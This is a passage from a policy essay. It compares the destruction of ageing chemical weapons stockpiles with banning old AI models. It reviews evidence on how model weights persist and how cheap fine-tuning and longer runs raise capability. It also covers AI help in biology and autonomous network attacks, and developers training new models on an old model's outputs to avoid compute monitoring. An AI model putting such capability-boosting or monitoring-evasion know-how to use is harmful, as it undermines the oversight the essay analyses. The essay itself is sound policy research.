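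In June 1985, Reagan sent Congress the findings of his commission on chemical weapons (Reagan 1985). The commissioners thought that the United States had to be able to retaliate to deter a chemical attack, that the existing stockpile did not give it an effective way to do so, and that binary munitions would be safer and more credible. They wanted to destroy the old stock, but only as part of a multibillion-dollar programme that would also produce new nerve gas weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Chemical Weapons Urged by Reagan Panel*. Supporters of the programme argued that the existing weapons were deteriorating and dangerous. Four Democratic senators complained that no commissioner was on record as opposing binary munitions and that four commissioners had admitted to strongly favouring them.

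The law that followed originally required the army to destroy the old stock "in conjunction with the acquisition of binary chemical weapons", according to the U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* (1994). From then on, the government could acquire no other kind of lethal chemical weapon, apart from small quantities for research and intelligence. If the binary munitions arrived late, the Secretary of Defense could keep up to a tenth of the old stock past the destruction deadline.

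Two other laws in the U.S. Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2009) follow the same logic. In 1983 Congress required the army to make one "serviceable" old shell permanently useless for every binary shell or bomb produced, so shells that had already rusted through didn't count. An AI developer that offered to delete only the models its customers had abandoned would be proposing the kind of trade that Congress ruled out. In 1987 Congress added that American chemical munitions should not leave Europe unless binary ones replaced them there at the same time.

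The Iraqi government, too, seems to have first responded to ageing weapons by looking for ones that would last longer. Its chemical agents spoiled quickly, and the CIA judged, in an assessment that The Black Vault has also published, that Iraq was probably developing binary weapons with a longer shelf life so that it could keep a large stockpile.

### What was wrong with the old stock

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised several administrations on chemical weapons, disputed the claim that the American weapons had worn out when he testified to senators in May 1982. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Binary Chemical Weapons* (1983) contains the transcript. The army checked every batch of agent and graded it from A, serviceable with no time limit, down to H, fit only for disposal. Meselson said that all the nerve agent in the army's heavy artillery shells was still grade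 A. Getting an old shell ready for use would cost $20 to $30, while a new binary shell would cost at least $550. The binary shells were only required to last 20 years, so he thought the old ones might outlast them.

Senator Jake Garn of Utah, where the army kept about 42% of the stock, largely agreed with him. Garn wanted to replace the old weapons with binary munitions, but he told Meselson that he was worried about moving the old weapons to a war and delivering them once they got there, not about storing them safely.

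The army's own assessment was much gloomier than Meselson's. In *The Disposition of the Current Stockpile of Chemical Munitions and Agents* (1988), Major Lawrence Rouse cites army figures that only 10% of the stockpile was useful for retaliation. Another 18% was of limited use, 11% was of no use, and 61% was "not in useful form".

That last category probably has little to do with decay. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond the Chemical Weapons Stockpile* (1998) lists roughly 12,000 tons of agent in munitions and 19,000 tons in bulk storage. The bulk share is 61%, which matches Rouse's figure, so the largest part of the "useless" stock was most likely agent that nobody had put into a weapon.

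Much of the rest was obsolete in the sense this comparison uses for AI models. The army had withdrawn the launchers for its M55 rockets, so Meselson thought it made no difference whether the rockets were deteriorating. Rouse reports that the army declared the rockets obsolete in 1981. The spray tanks were designed for the F-4 and older aircraft, which the air force was phasing out. To use them, a pilot had to fly low, slowly and in a straight line over the enemy. The army was also retiring the guns that fired some of the smaller shells. Rouse thought the heavy shells were of limited use too because of their short range, but Meselson called this a common misconception.

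Neither man had much test evidence for his claims. GAO's *Chemical Warfare* (1983) found that most arguments about chemical warfare had no empirical basis, and that the American weapons were not very reliable because so little was known about how they worked or how useful they were. The case for replacing the stock was based partly on real decay but more on obsolescence, and supporters tended to call both deterioration.

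### How replacement turned into abolition

The table shows how the American government gradually separated destroying old weapons from buying new ones. The entries for 1969 and 1990 come from a chronology in the Department of War's *DoW Recovered Chemical Warfare Material (RCWM) Program*.

| Year | Decision | Old weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | President Nixon renounces first use of lethal chemical weapons | Kept for retaliation | None in production |
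| 1983 | Congress sets the one-for-one rule | One scrapped for each new one | Allowed from October 1985, with conditions |
| 1985 | Congress orders the stock destroyed | To go by September 1994 | Bought at the same time |
| 1990 | The government ends the binary programmes | Still to be destroyed | Abandoned |
| 1992 | Congress removes the link to binary munitions and adds them to the army's disposal work | To go by the end of 2004 | To be destroyed as well |
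| 1993 | The United States signs the Chemical Weapons Convention | Banned | Banned |

By the time the government gave up on binary munitions, the order to destroy the older chemical weapons was five years old and no longer depended on anyone wanting a ban. The law had set up an army organisation under a general officer to do the work, given it a separate account in the defence budget, and required an annual report to Congress. Legislators who wanted to abolish chemical weapons in 1992 only had to delete the sentence about replacements, which was easier than passing the whole law from scratch.

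Decay therefore contributed to chemical disarmament, but indirectly. It helped persuade people who wanted chemical weapons to vote for destroying the ones they had, and events unrelated to decay then eliminated the replacements.

### Reasons that had nothing to do with age

Chemical weapons were not especially useful against a well-equipped army. Meselson told the senators that soldiers in modern protective clothing were, for practical purposes, invulnerable to them. Chemical shells were fired to make the enemy put on that clothing, which slows soldiers down. He estimated that if about 5% of the shells fired were chemical, an enemy commander would have to keep his troops protected, and that the existing stock was enough for 30 days of full-scale war in Europe.

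Civilians had no such protection. Meselson and the British arms-control specialist Julian Perry Robinson had calculated that several limited chemical attacks in West Germany would kill or nearly kill people without masks over an area of 45 square kilometres. Given that risk, European governments were unlikely to accept more American chemical weapons. In April 1982, on the anniversary of the first gas attack of the First World War, the party of the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, resolved to ask for the removal of the American chemical weapons already in the country. Representative John Porter, a Republican opponent of binary munitions, told the Los Angeles Times that they were too expensive and that America's allies would not let them in.

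The aversion to using gas that led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925 long predated the problem of leaking shells. The United States ratified the protocol only in 1975, with reservations, but the 1985 law that paired the destruction of old chemical weapons with new ones also urged the president to reaffirm the protocol.

The end of the Cold War removed the main argument for binary munitions, which was the Soviet chemical threat. In June 1990 the American and Soviet presidents signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, and by 1993 the United States and Russia had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

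Supporters of binary munitions thought that rearming would make the Soviet Union more willing to disarm. Reagan told Congress that the binary programme would help the negotiations. *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, published by AUSA, an association that supports the US army, argued that the Soviet Union had little incentive to give up its superiority unless the United States rebuilt its own deterrent. If they were right, decay made disarmament easier by provoking a rearmament that the United States could then trade away. The timing fits this explanation, since an agreement followed within a few years of the new programme, but it also fits the view that the Soviet government was by then giving up many kinds of expensive military competition and would have dropped this one anyway. I find the second explanation more plausible, because Soviet concessions at the time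 went far beyond chemical weapons.

### Costs and missed deadlines

In October 1985, Congress's auditors reported an army estimate that building and running a destruction plant at every storage site would cost about $1.7 billion, give or take 30%, according to LegiStorm's *Cost Estimates for Demilitarization and Production*. Making the binary munitions would have cost another $2.7 billion over eight years. A few months earlier, the Los Angeles Times had put the cost of destruction at tens of billions, which was closer to the final cost of roughly $40 billion.

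Saving on storage was therefore a poor reason to destroy the weapons, since it was cheaper to leave the shells in their bunkers and deal with the leaks. Rouse puts the cost of maintaining and guarding the whole stock at about $63.8 million a year. At that rate, the original estimate for destroying the weapons would have covered about 27 years of storage, and the final cost more than a century, even after allowing for inflation.

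The deadlines slipped as the costs rose. Congress first told the army to finish by September 1994, then by April 1997, July 1999 and December 2004. Once the United States had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's dates applied instead. The army missed both the ten-year deadline of April 2007 and the final one of April 2012. It destroyed the last weapon on 7 July 2023, almost 29 years after Congress's first deadline. This also completed the destruction of the 72,304 metric tons that all the treaty's members had declared.

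Decay caused some of this delay. For example, thickened or foaming mustard forced the plants to change their methods. Rouse cites a 1985 study which estimated that handling alone could cause up to 1.6% of the M55 rockets to start leaking, a serious problem for planners who were considering moving them to a central plant.

But much of the delay would have happened even with new nerve agent. The law required maximum protection for workers, the public and the environment. With one exception in Utah, the army could not test its other plants until it had proved the technology on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. In 1992 Congress told the army to consider alternatives to burning at the smaller sites and to set up citizens' commissions to hear local concerns. In 1994 Congress banned the army from moving the munitions between states. People near the depots were worried about nerve agent in the air,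 and new agent would have worried them at least as much.

### When a weapon is too old to count

The treaty's lighter rules for weapons made between 1925 and 1946 apply only to unusable ones, but its negotiators never settled how to judge whether a weapon was usable. John Walker, drawing on 35 years as a British official working on arms control, explains in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024) that they left the criteria to a preparatory commission, which couldn't agree on them either.

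Walker thinks that judging whether an old chemical shell was usable should have been an easy technical job. An ammunition expert can see whether a shell is badly rusted, or whether the metal band that grips the gun barrel has lost its shape. But the agent inside a ruined shell may still be fairly pure, and someone could recover it and put it into a new munition, although the shell may be too unstable for anyone to do this safely. Whether the shell is "unusable" depends on whether the inspector is judging the shell, the agent, or the chance that a determined person would try to recover the agent.

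In the end, inspectors used criteria that a few member states had supplied, and Walker says the lack of agreement made no practical difference. That seems right over the long run, although the lack of agreement delayed the inspectors' early reports. The owner had to destroy the weapon under either label, so calling it "old" only changed how closely inspectors watched. If the label had allowed the owner to keep the weapon, states would have had a strong reason to argue over how each shell was labelled.

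### The weapons Japan left in China

The treaty has separate obligations for weapons that one country abandoned in another. The country that abandoned them must supply the money, experts and facilities to destroy them, as the Government of Japan's *Japan's Efforts and Progress on the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2023) acknowledges. Japanese forces buried or dumped large numbers of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War. These munitions have caused more than 2,000 casualties since the war, by an incomplete count from China's Foreign Ministry.

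Figures on the progress so far come from the OPCW (2017), Japan's Cabinet Office and China's defence ministry. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘주머니 손’ 중국 외교부 국장, 일본에 전쟁 중 중국에 묻은 화학무기 신속한* reports the Japanese figures, and the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *陸國防部發布日遺化武紀錄片 要求日本：還我淨土！* (2026) reports the Chinese ones.

| Date | Items found or recovered | Items destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | about 56,000 | about 46,000 |
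| End of 2023 | more than 118,000 | 88,000 |
| August 2026 | more than 190,000 | more than 160,000 |

Nobody knows how many are left. In 2017 the OPCW estimated that there were 330,000 items at one site, Haerbaling in the north-eastern province of Jilin, while later Japanese estimates put the number still buried across all sites at more than 100,000. China's defence ministry calls the items recovered so far the tip of the iceberg.

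The original deadline was 2007. It moved to 2012, and Japan later aimed to finish at Haerbaling by 2022, according to the news site Rappler. The current plan runs to 2027. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, Shen (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that Japan had missed four deadlines and was increasingly likely to miss a fifth.

The figures support him only roughly, because the two governments may not count items in the same way. Between the end of 2023 and August 2026, the number destroyed rose by about 72,000, or some 2,250 a month. About 30,000 recovered items were still waiting to be destroyed. If 100,000 were buried at the end of 2023 and workers have since dug up 72,000 of them, another 28,000 remain in the ground. Even on this low estimate, destroying all 58,000 at the same pace would take until about October 2028, nearly a year after Japan's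 target.

Decay makes chemical disarmament slower and more dangerous. Anadolu's *Japanese nationals injured during disposal of abandoned chemical weapons in China* (2026) reports that shells ruptured during disposal work in Jilin on 26 May 2026 and contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers, both of whom survived. The munitions are also hard to find, and China wants Japan to provide better information about where Japanese troops buried them.

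Money and politics also affect disarmament. According to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Japan cut its budget for destroying the weapons by 22% in 2026. Shen blames a lack of commitment, but his speech ties the issue to a quarrel over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, so his account is hardly neutral. Still, 80 years of corrosion have not got rid of the weapons, and they remain a burden for both countries long after any army would have wanted them.

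### Why nobody could close Iraq's account

Decay can also destroy the evidence that inspectors need. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical weapons and give them up under supervision. According to Zanders, Hart and colleagues (2003), in *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*, diplomats expected inspectors to check Iraq's declarations and settle the matter quickly. Instead, Iraq obstructed the inspections, and its declarations did not match what the inspectors found. It had also secretly destroyed some weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of this.

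Suppose Iraqi officials say that they blew up 1,000 sarin shells in a pit, and inspectors dig there several years later. The inspectors may find metal fragments and the chemicals that sarin breaks down into. From these they could tell that the pit had held sarin, but not whether there had been 1,000 shells or 600. If the shells had been intact, the inspectors could have counted them and sampled the agent.

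Small errors in the records were enough to leave large gaps. Iraq said it had fired 101,000 munitions at Iran. If its officers had miscounted by 1%, about 1,000 munitions would be missing from the records or counted twice. Iraq also said it had lost about 550 mustard shells shortly after the Gulf War. A shell that leaked dry in the desert, one that a clerk never recorded and one that somebody has hidden all leave the same gap in the records.

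Decay made some missing weapons less worrying. Iraqi sarin was of such poor quality that a forgotten rocket from the 1980s was no basis for an attack in 2002, so an inspector could reasonably have worried less about missing sarin than about missing mustard, which lasts. But this did not show where the weapons had gone, and governments that suspected Iraq of cheating were not inclined to accept the argument.

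Zanders and colleagues describe how it became unclear when, if ever, Iraq could be said to have met its obligations. The inspectors left in December 1998, returned in November 2002 and stopped work when the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. By that October, American search teams had found no chemical weapons. Troops later came across old munitions of the sort that poor record-keeping would leave behind. Inspectors checking whether a government had deleted a model's weights would have even less evidence, since deletion leaves no traces in the soil.

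### How much of the ban decay explains

Decay mattered most once production had stopped. Each year the army had a slightly older stock and fewer working weapons to fire it from. It would slowly disarm if nothing was done, so people who wanted to keep a chemical deterrent pressed hard for binary munitions. Halting the training of new AI models would not have this effect, because existing models would keep working as well as before.

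Decay and obsolescence also meant that the old weapons had few defenders. Even the Stoessel commission, which wanted chemical weapons, was happy to get rid of the existing ones. This is the best historical evidence that owners give up what they no longer value, but it applies only to the old weapons.

The binary munitions are a better test of whether decay explains the ban. They were new, and their supporters considered them safer and more effective than anything else in the American arsenal, but the United States gave them up along with the rest. If it had been disarming because its chemical weapons were worn out, it would have kept these.

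Age seems to have played little part in Syria's disarmament either. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Russia and the United States then negotiated a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and inspections began that October. Syria declared more than 1,300 metric tons of agents and precursors, and their destruction was complete by January 2016. Costanzi points out that chemical attacks killed 1,444 people in Syria in the year before it joined the treaty and 517 in the six years after. Most of the earlier deaths came from the attack on Ghouta, so the comparison is less solid than it looks. The Syrian government gave up a stock it had just shown it could use, under diplomatic pressure and in the middle of a war.

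## Whether an old model stays as dangerous as it was

Nerve agent stored in American bunkers lost some of its strength while Congress debated what to do with it, but a file of model weights does not degrade as long as somebody maintains it. Drives fail, and stray errors can change a few bits, but the owner can detect the damage with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. The owner can then replace the damaged copy with a good one.

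This takes very little effort. Suppose a drive has a 5% chance of failing in any year, and the owner keeps three copies, checks them once a month and replaces any that have failed. The weights disappear only if all three drives fail in the same month. If the failures are independent, the chance of that over ten years is about 1 in 115,000. (A fire could destroy three drives in one room, so a careful owner would keep one somewhere else.)

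### Old weights on new machines

Weights need software to run them, and the software needs chips that it supports. Programmers often preserve old software in a container, which bundles a program with the other software it depends on but can't include the chip. Programs use Nvidia's chips through software called CUDA. *Repro* (2022), which describes a library for rerunning other researchers' code, warns that a new GPU may require a newer version of CUDA than an old model's code can work with. The model then won't run on that GPU until somebody updates the code.

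*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) gives some idea of how often outdated software is a problem. It reports attempts to reproduce 90 documented bugs from older deep-learning programs, of which 49 (54%) succeeded. Software versions caused 19 of the failures, in some cases because nobody could install the old version any more. Most of the other programs ran on newer versions after minor changes.

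Running an old model is easier than reproducing an old bug, which may exist only in the old version of the software. A model's calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and a competent programmer can rewrite it for a new chip. The owner can also keep an old computer. An obscure model whose developer has gone out of business may become awkward to run, but this would not stop a government or a determined group.

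### Knowledge that goes out of date

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training stops. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Llama 2, a Meta model whose training data ended in September 2022. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, so the model's answer was already wrong when its training data ended.

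Several groups have measured the effect. Dai, Teehan and Ren (*Are LLMs Prescient?*, 2024) asked models to predict the answers to about 31,500 questions generated from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Guan, Jin and colleagues (*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, 2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about treatment recommendations that had changed from one edition of a medical guideline to the next. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (*LibEvoBench*, 2026) tested whether models could correctly use three popular software libraries across 29 versions, and compared functions that had changed with those that had not.

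| Study | Result on newer or changed material | Effect of supplying current information |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Accuracy fell by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple choice over five years | Better accuracy, but the decline continued |
| Guan and colleagues | Accuracy fell steadily the more recent the guideline | Between 3% worse and 14% better |
| Cipollone and colleagues | Even the strongest models scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed | 10 to 20 points better when given the documentation |

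Neither the medical nor the software test showed a sudden drop at the date when training stopped. Guan and colleagues suggest that new medical knowledge appears less often in the training data than older guidelines, which have been cited for years. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 71.1% of their questions correctly and the newer GPT-5 answered 70.7%, so the later release didn't help. *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that large models went stale as small ones did, and that a model with more recent training data could outperform one 60% larger that lacked it.

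Giving a model the right information is a partial remedy. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study in which models used withdrawn software functions 25% to 38% of the time, and warns that a model may not follow correct documentation it has been given. In tests by Cipollone and colleagues, telling a model which version of the software to write for made no difference.

A model's knowledge of current events is therefore the part that comes closest to decaying. But most of the knowledge that would worry people drafting a ban is old. German chemists first made sarin in 1938, for example. If Guan and colleagues are right about why models do better on older guidelines, an old model retains long-established science best. Outdated knowledge matters much more in a model that trades shares or writes software for the newest systems.

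### Getting more out of the same weights

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training. They include giving it tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, organising several copies into a team, choosing the best of many answers, and fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. To compare these, the paper calculates how much extra training would have achieved the same improvement. If a model trained with *C* operations does as well after an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with *C′*, then

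$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was taught by its developers to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped as much as multiplying Toolformer's training computation by more than 20. Teaching it to use them took about 0.1% of the original training computation. The search engine and calendar also make up for some of what a model doesn't know because its training has ended.

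Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, so those percentages would be $500,000 and $5,000. Some techniques also make the model up to 100 times as expensive to run.

Such gains are a problem for compute thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations is at half the European Union's threshold. With a gain of 5, it would do as well on some task as a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 2.5 times the threshold, but the fine-tuning would have added less than 1% to its operation count.

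The 2023 estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results, and a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model 20 times better in general. Developers have since built some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into their models before release, so a model from 2026 probably has less left to gain from them than GPT-3 did.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues improved a hacking agent's score on a set of practice puzzles by more than 40% in relative terms, using eight hours on one H100 chip or the equivalent. That would cost $24 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A 40% relative improvement would take an agent from solving half the puzzles to solving 70%.

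Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that it still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the company's advanced training methods did not bring the larger model up to that level. This is useful evidence that fine-tuning has limits, although it comes from a company deciding whether to release its own product and reflects the methods of 2025.

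The two results are compatible if fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that the weights already contain. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes from enabling it to do something it couldn't do before. If most gains are only in reliability, fine-tuning can improve an old model only up to a limit. Regulators enforcing a ban would have to estimate that limit, because the model's test performance could be well below it.

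Developers could then also limit how dangerous a model can become by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that this gives open-weight models safeguards that are harder to remove. Filtering can only help with future models, because it can't change weights that people have already downloaded.

### Running a model for longer

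Someone can also improve a model's results without changing the weights, by letting it work for longer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has tested more than 30 frontier models since it began in 2023. It has studied this effect most closely in hacking, where it limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can read and write in each attempt.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could complete hacking tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours, with 80% success, when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Raising the limit to 50 million extended this to tasks that would take an expert about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens.

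According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, older models also gained from longer runs, but less than newer ones did. Success rose by about the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled, so the last few points are expensive. But an attempt at 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. If running a model becomes cheaper, the owner of an old one can afford to run it for longer and get better results from the same weights.

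Using more computation at the time of use can't make an old model match every newer one. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the institute where Barnett works, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation at the time of use to match the better-trained one. At the same rate, a model trained with a hundredth would need about 630 times as much. But performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more computation do better at any given number of tokens.

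Longer runs also help most when a model can check its own work. A model can run a program, see whether it works and try again. But on a test of health questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Laboratory biology is probably more like the health test than like hacking, since an experiment can take days to show whether it worked.

An official finding that a model is safe therefore goes out of date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that tests its models with the tools available "in the current ecosystem". That is sensible for deciding on a release, but three years later the model may still be in use with much better tools, and an inspector who relied on the original test would underestimate what the model can do. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures introduced before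 a model reaches the level considered dangerous. A ban defined by capability level would need the same margin.

A chemical arsenal has no parallel to this, because shells do not improve in storage. The danger from an old model's surviving or improved ability depends on the harm in question. If newer defences or rivals can cancel out what the model does, it becomes less dangerous as better models overtake it. Otherwise, it stays dangerous for as long as it exists.

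### Biology and chemistry

The human body doesn't change between model releases, so an old model's help with making a virus stays as dangerous as it was. The evidence is less clear on how much the models helped to begin with.

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

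The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI. The researchers had expected a much higher success rate and a large benefit from AI.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
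| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result for the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Actual result for growing cells alone | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and grew their cells about six days sooner.

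The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices couldn't always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

Most of the models in the trial have since been overtaken, so it now shows how much outdated models help a novice. They help a little, and possibly not at all with the hardest steps. This is reassuring about the models of 2025, but their age is not the reason. If someone repeated the trial today with the same weights, the cells would grow as they did then, and the participants might well do better because they would have more experience with AI. Hong and colleagues say that their results shouldn't serve as an estimate of the worst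 case. They also mention a newer specialised tool that makes far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the weaknesses they saw.

Other evidence sounds more alarming. AISI says that AI models have "far surpassed PhD-level expertise" on its chemistry and biology tests. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's findings, but its headline goes further than Hong's trial supports on whether novices can finish the work. Written tests probably measure what a trained scientist could get from a model better than what a novice could, since a scientist would spot the wrong answers and know what to ask next. An old model may therefore be more dangerous in the hands of a few experts than in those of many beginners.

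Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether it reached the High level in biology and whether it was much better than the open-weight models already available. Wallace and colleagues concluded that it might add slightly to what those models could do in biology. Comparing models this way is reasonable for a single company, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equivalent. But each release raises the baseline for the next comparison, so a series of small additions could reach a dangerous level without any one developer appearing responsible. A government that wanted to ban that level would have to rely on a fixed test, such as whether a model reaches High.

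In biology, the evidence suggests that obsolescence makes a ban harder. An old model clearly stays as dangerous as it was, because a newer model doesn't make its advice less useful. The evidence that models of the 2025 generation were dangerous enough to be worth banning is much weaker. The same reasoning applies to chemical weapons, although nobody has published a comparable trial for chemistry, and protective equipment helps soldiers far more than civilians.

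### Hacking

Computer systems do change, often because of what newer models find. An old model can't exploit a flaw that the user has already patched.

But many users never install the patch. Suppose a flaw affects 100,000 computers, and the owners of 90% of them fix it within a month while the rest never do. The average danger from the old model falls by 90%, because the model is useless against the patched computers. It remains exactly as dangerous as before to the other 10,000, which could include a hospital's computers.

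Old models may be particularly well suited to old systems. Cipollone and colleagues note that large software projects often rely on library versions well behind the latest release, and the models in their study were most accurate on older versions. They tested ordinary programming, not attacks, but if the same pattern holds for hacking, an old model's knowledge is least out of date for systems that nobody maintains.

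AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour simulated attack on a company in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had never completed the second simulation, so two versions of a model with the same name can differ considerably. Based on the earlier version, AISI judged that the model could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" networks on its own.

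The simulated networks had no defenders, and the test began with the attacker already inside. AISI therefore says its results don't show how models would fare against well-defended systems. But many systems are weakly defended. Anthropic has since deprecated Mythos Preview, but any surviving copy would still have the ability that AISI measured.

Running such an attack is also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full attempt at one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far. An attacker could afford to try the cheaper model on many small organisations, even if most attempts failed. Safeguards barely affected AISI's tests of open-weight models.

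Newer models help defenders. When AISI ran several leading models against a test copy of its own systems, every one found weaknesses worth fixing. But AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, so a defender who checks a system only with the latest model may miss something an older one would find. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra computation affected attack and defence tasks differently, so a defender can't assume that using as much computation as an attacker will be enough.

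The evidence on hacking is divided. An old model probably becomes less dangerous as software companies fix flaws and defenders adopt better models, which supports the view that obsolescence makes a ban easier. But some danger remains, and it may not fall at all for organisations that don't update. Confidence in this conclusion should be only moderate, because AISI tested models against undefended networks. A more useful experiment would test an old model against a network that a newer one had helped to protect.

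### Armies and companies

A model's rank against its rivals matters most in direct contests such as financial trading and probably war, where a small lead can bring a large reward. Pilz and colleagues also mention law and entertainment.

An old model is also at a disadvantage because its training data is out of date. The models that Dai and colleagues tested became worse at predicting the news as their training data aged, even when they could read recent articles. An old model used to forecast markets or an enemy's movements would therefore become less useful in absolute terms, as well as compared with its rivals.

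There are two exceptions. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company that was ahead at the start may keep its customers through scale or habit after its model has lost its lead. The second exception matters more for a ban. A model that would be useless against a major power could still be a great advantage against a poor country or a government's own citizens. Similarly, chemical weapons did little to well-protected soldiers but killed many civilians in Syria.

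The evidence fairly firmly supports the view that ageing makes a ban easier where models compete commercially, since developers retire their own old models. The same view is plausible for military rivalry between well-equipped states, but the argument there is an analogy with commerce, and it doesn't extend to unequal conflicts.

### AI research

An old model could also be dangerous because it helps someone build a new one. Barnett is especially worried about models that can automate AI research, because running them could make algorithms more efficient without a large training run that inspectors could detect. He adds that developers may be more tempted to build such models because their danger may be less obvious than that of models that can directly cause harm.

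An old model can also help train a better one. MIRI describes how a developer could run an existing model for a long time on each problem, collect its best answers and train a better model on them, then repeat the process with the new model. Each round turns computation used to run a model, which is hard to monitor, into training data. The United States tried to count some of this computation in its 2025 export rule for the same reason.

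An old model's outdated knowledge is only a minor obstacle to using it for AI research. The tests by Cipollone and colleagues covered PyTorch, which many AI researchers use to train models, and an old model would make more mistakes with PyTorch's newest functions. But a researcher could give the model the documentation or keep using an older version of PyTorch.

How much the old model matters depends on which other models are available. While development continues freely, researchers will use the newest models for this work, and one from two years ago adds almost nothing. Under a ban that removed the newest models, the old one could be the best research assistant available.

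This tentatively favours the view that obsolescence makes a ban harder. The argument rests mostly on how training works, and nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it speeds up research enough to matter. If no model that a ban would leave in private hands is that capable, old weights are a small problem. If some are, a government would have to treat their weights as part of the means of making dangerous models, much as the chemical weapons treaty covers factories as well as shells.

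## How soon others can rebuild a banned capability

If a government destroyed every copy of a dangerous model, the people who trained it would still know how, and everyone else would know that it was possible. Training it again would also take less computation every year. Destroying the weights therefore protects people only until somebody trains an equivalent. If that takes a year, a ban that only destroys weights achieves little.

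### Estimates of the yearly fall

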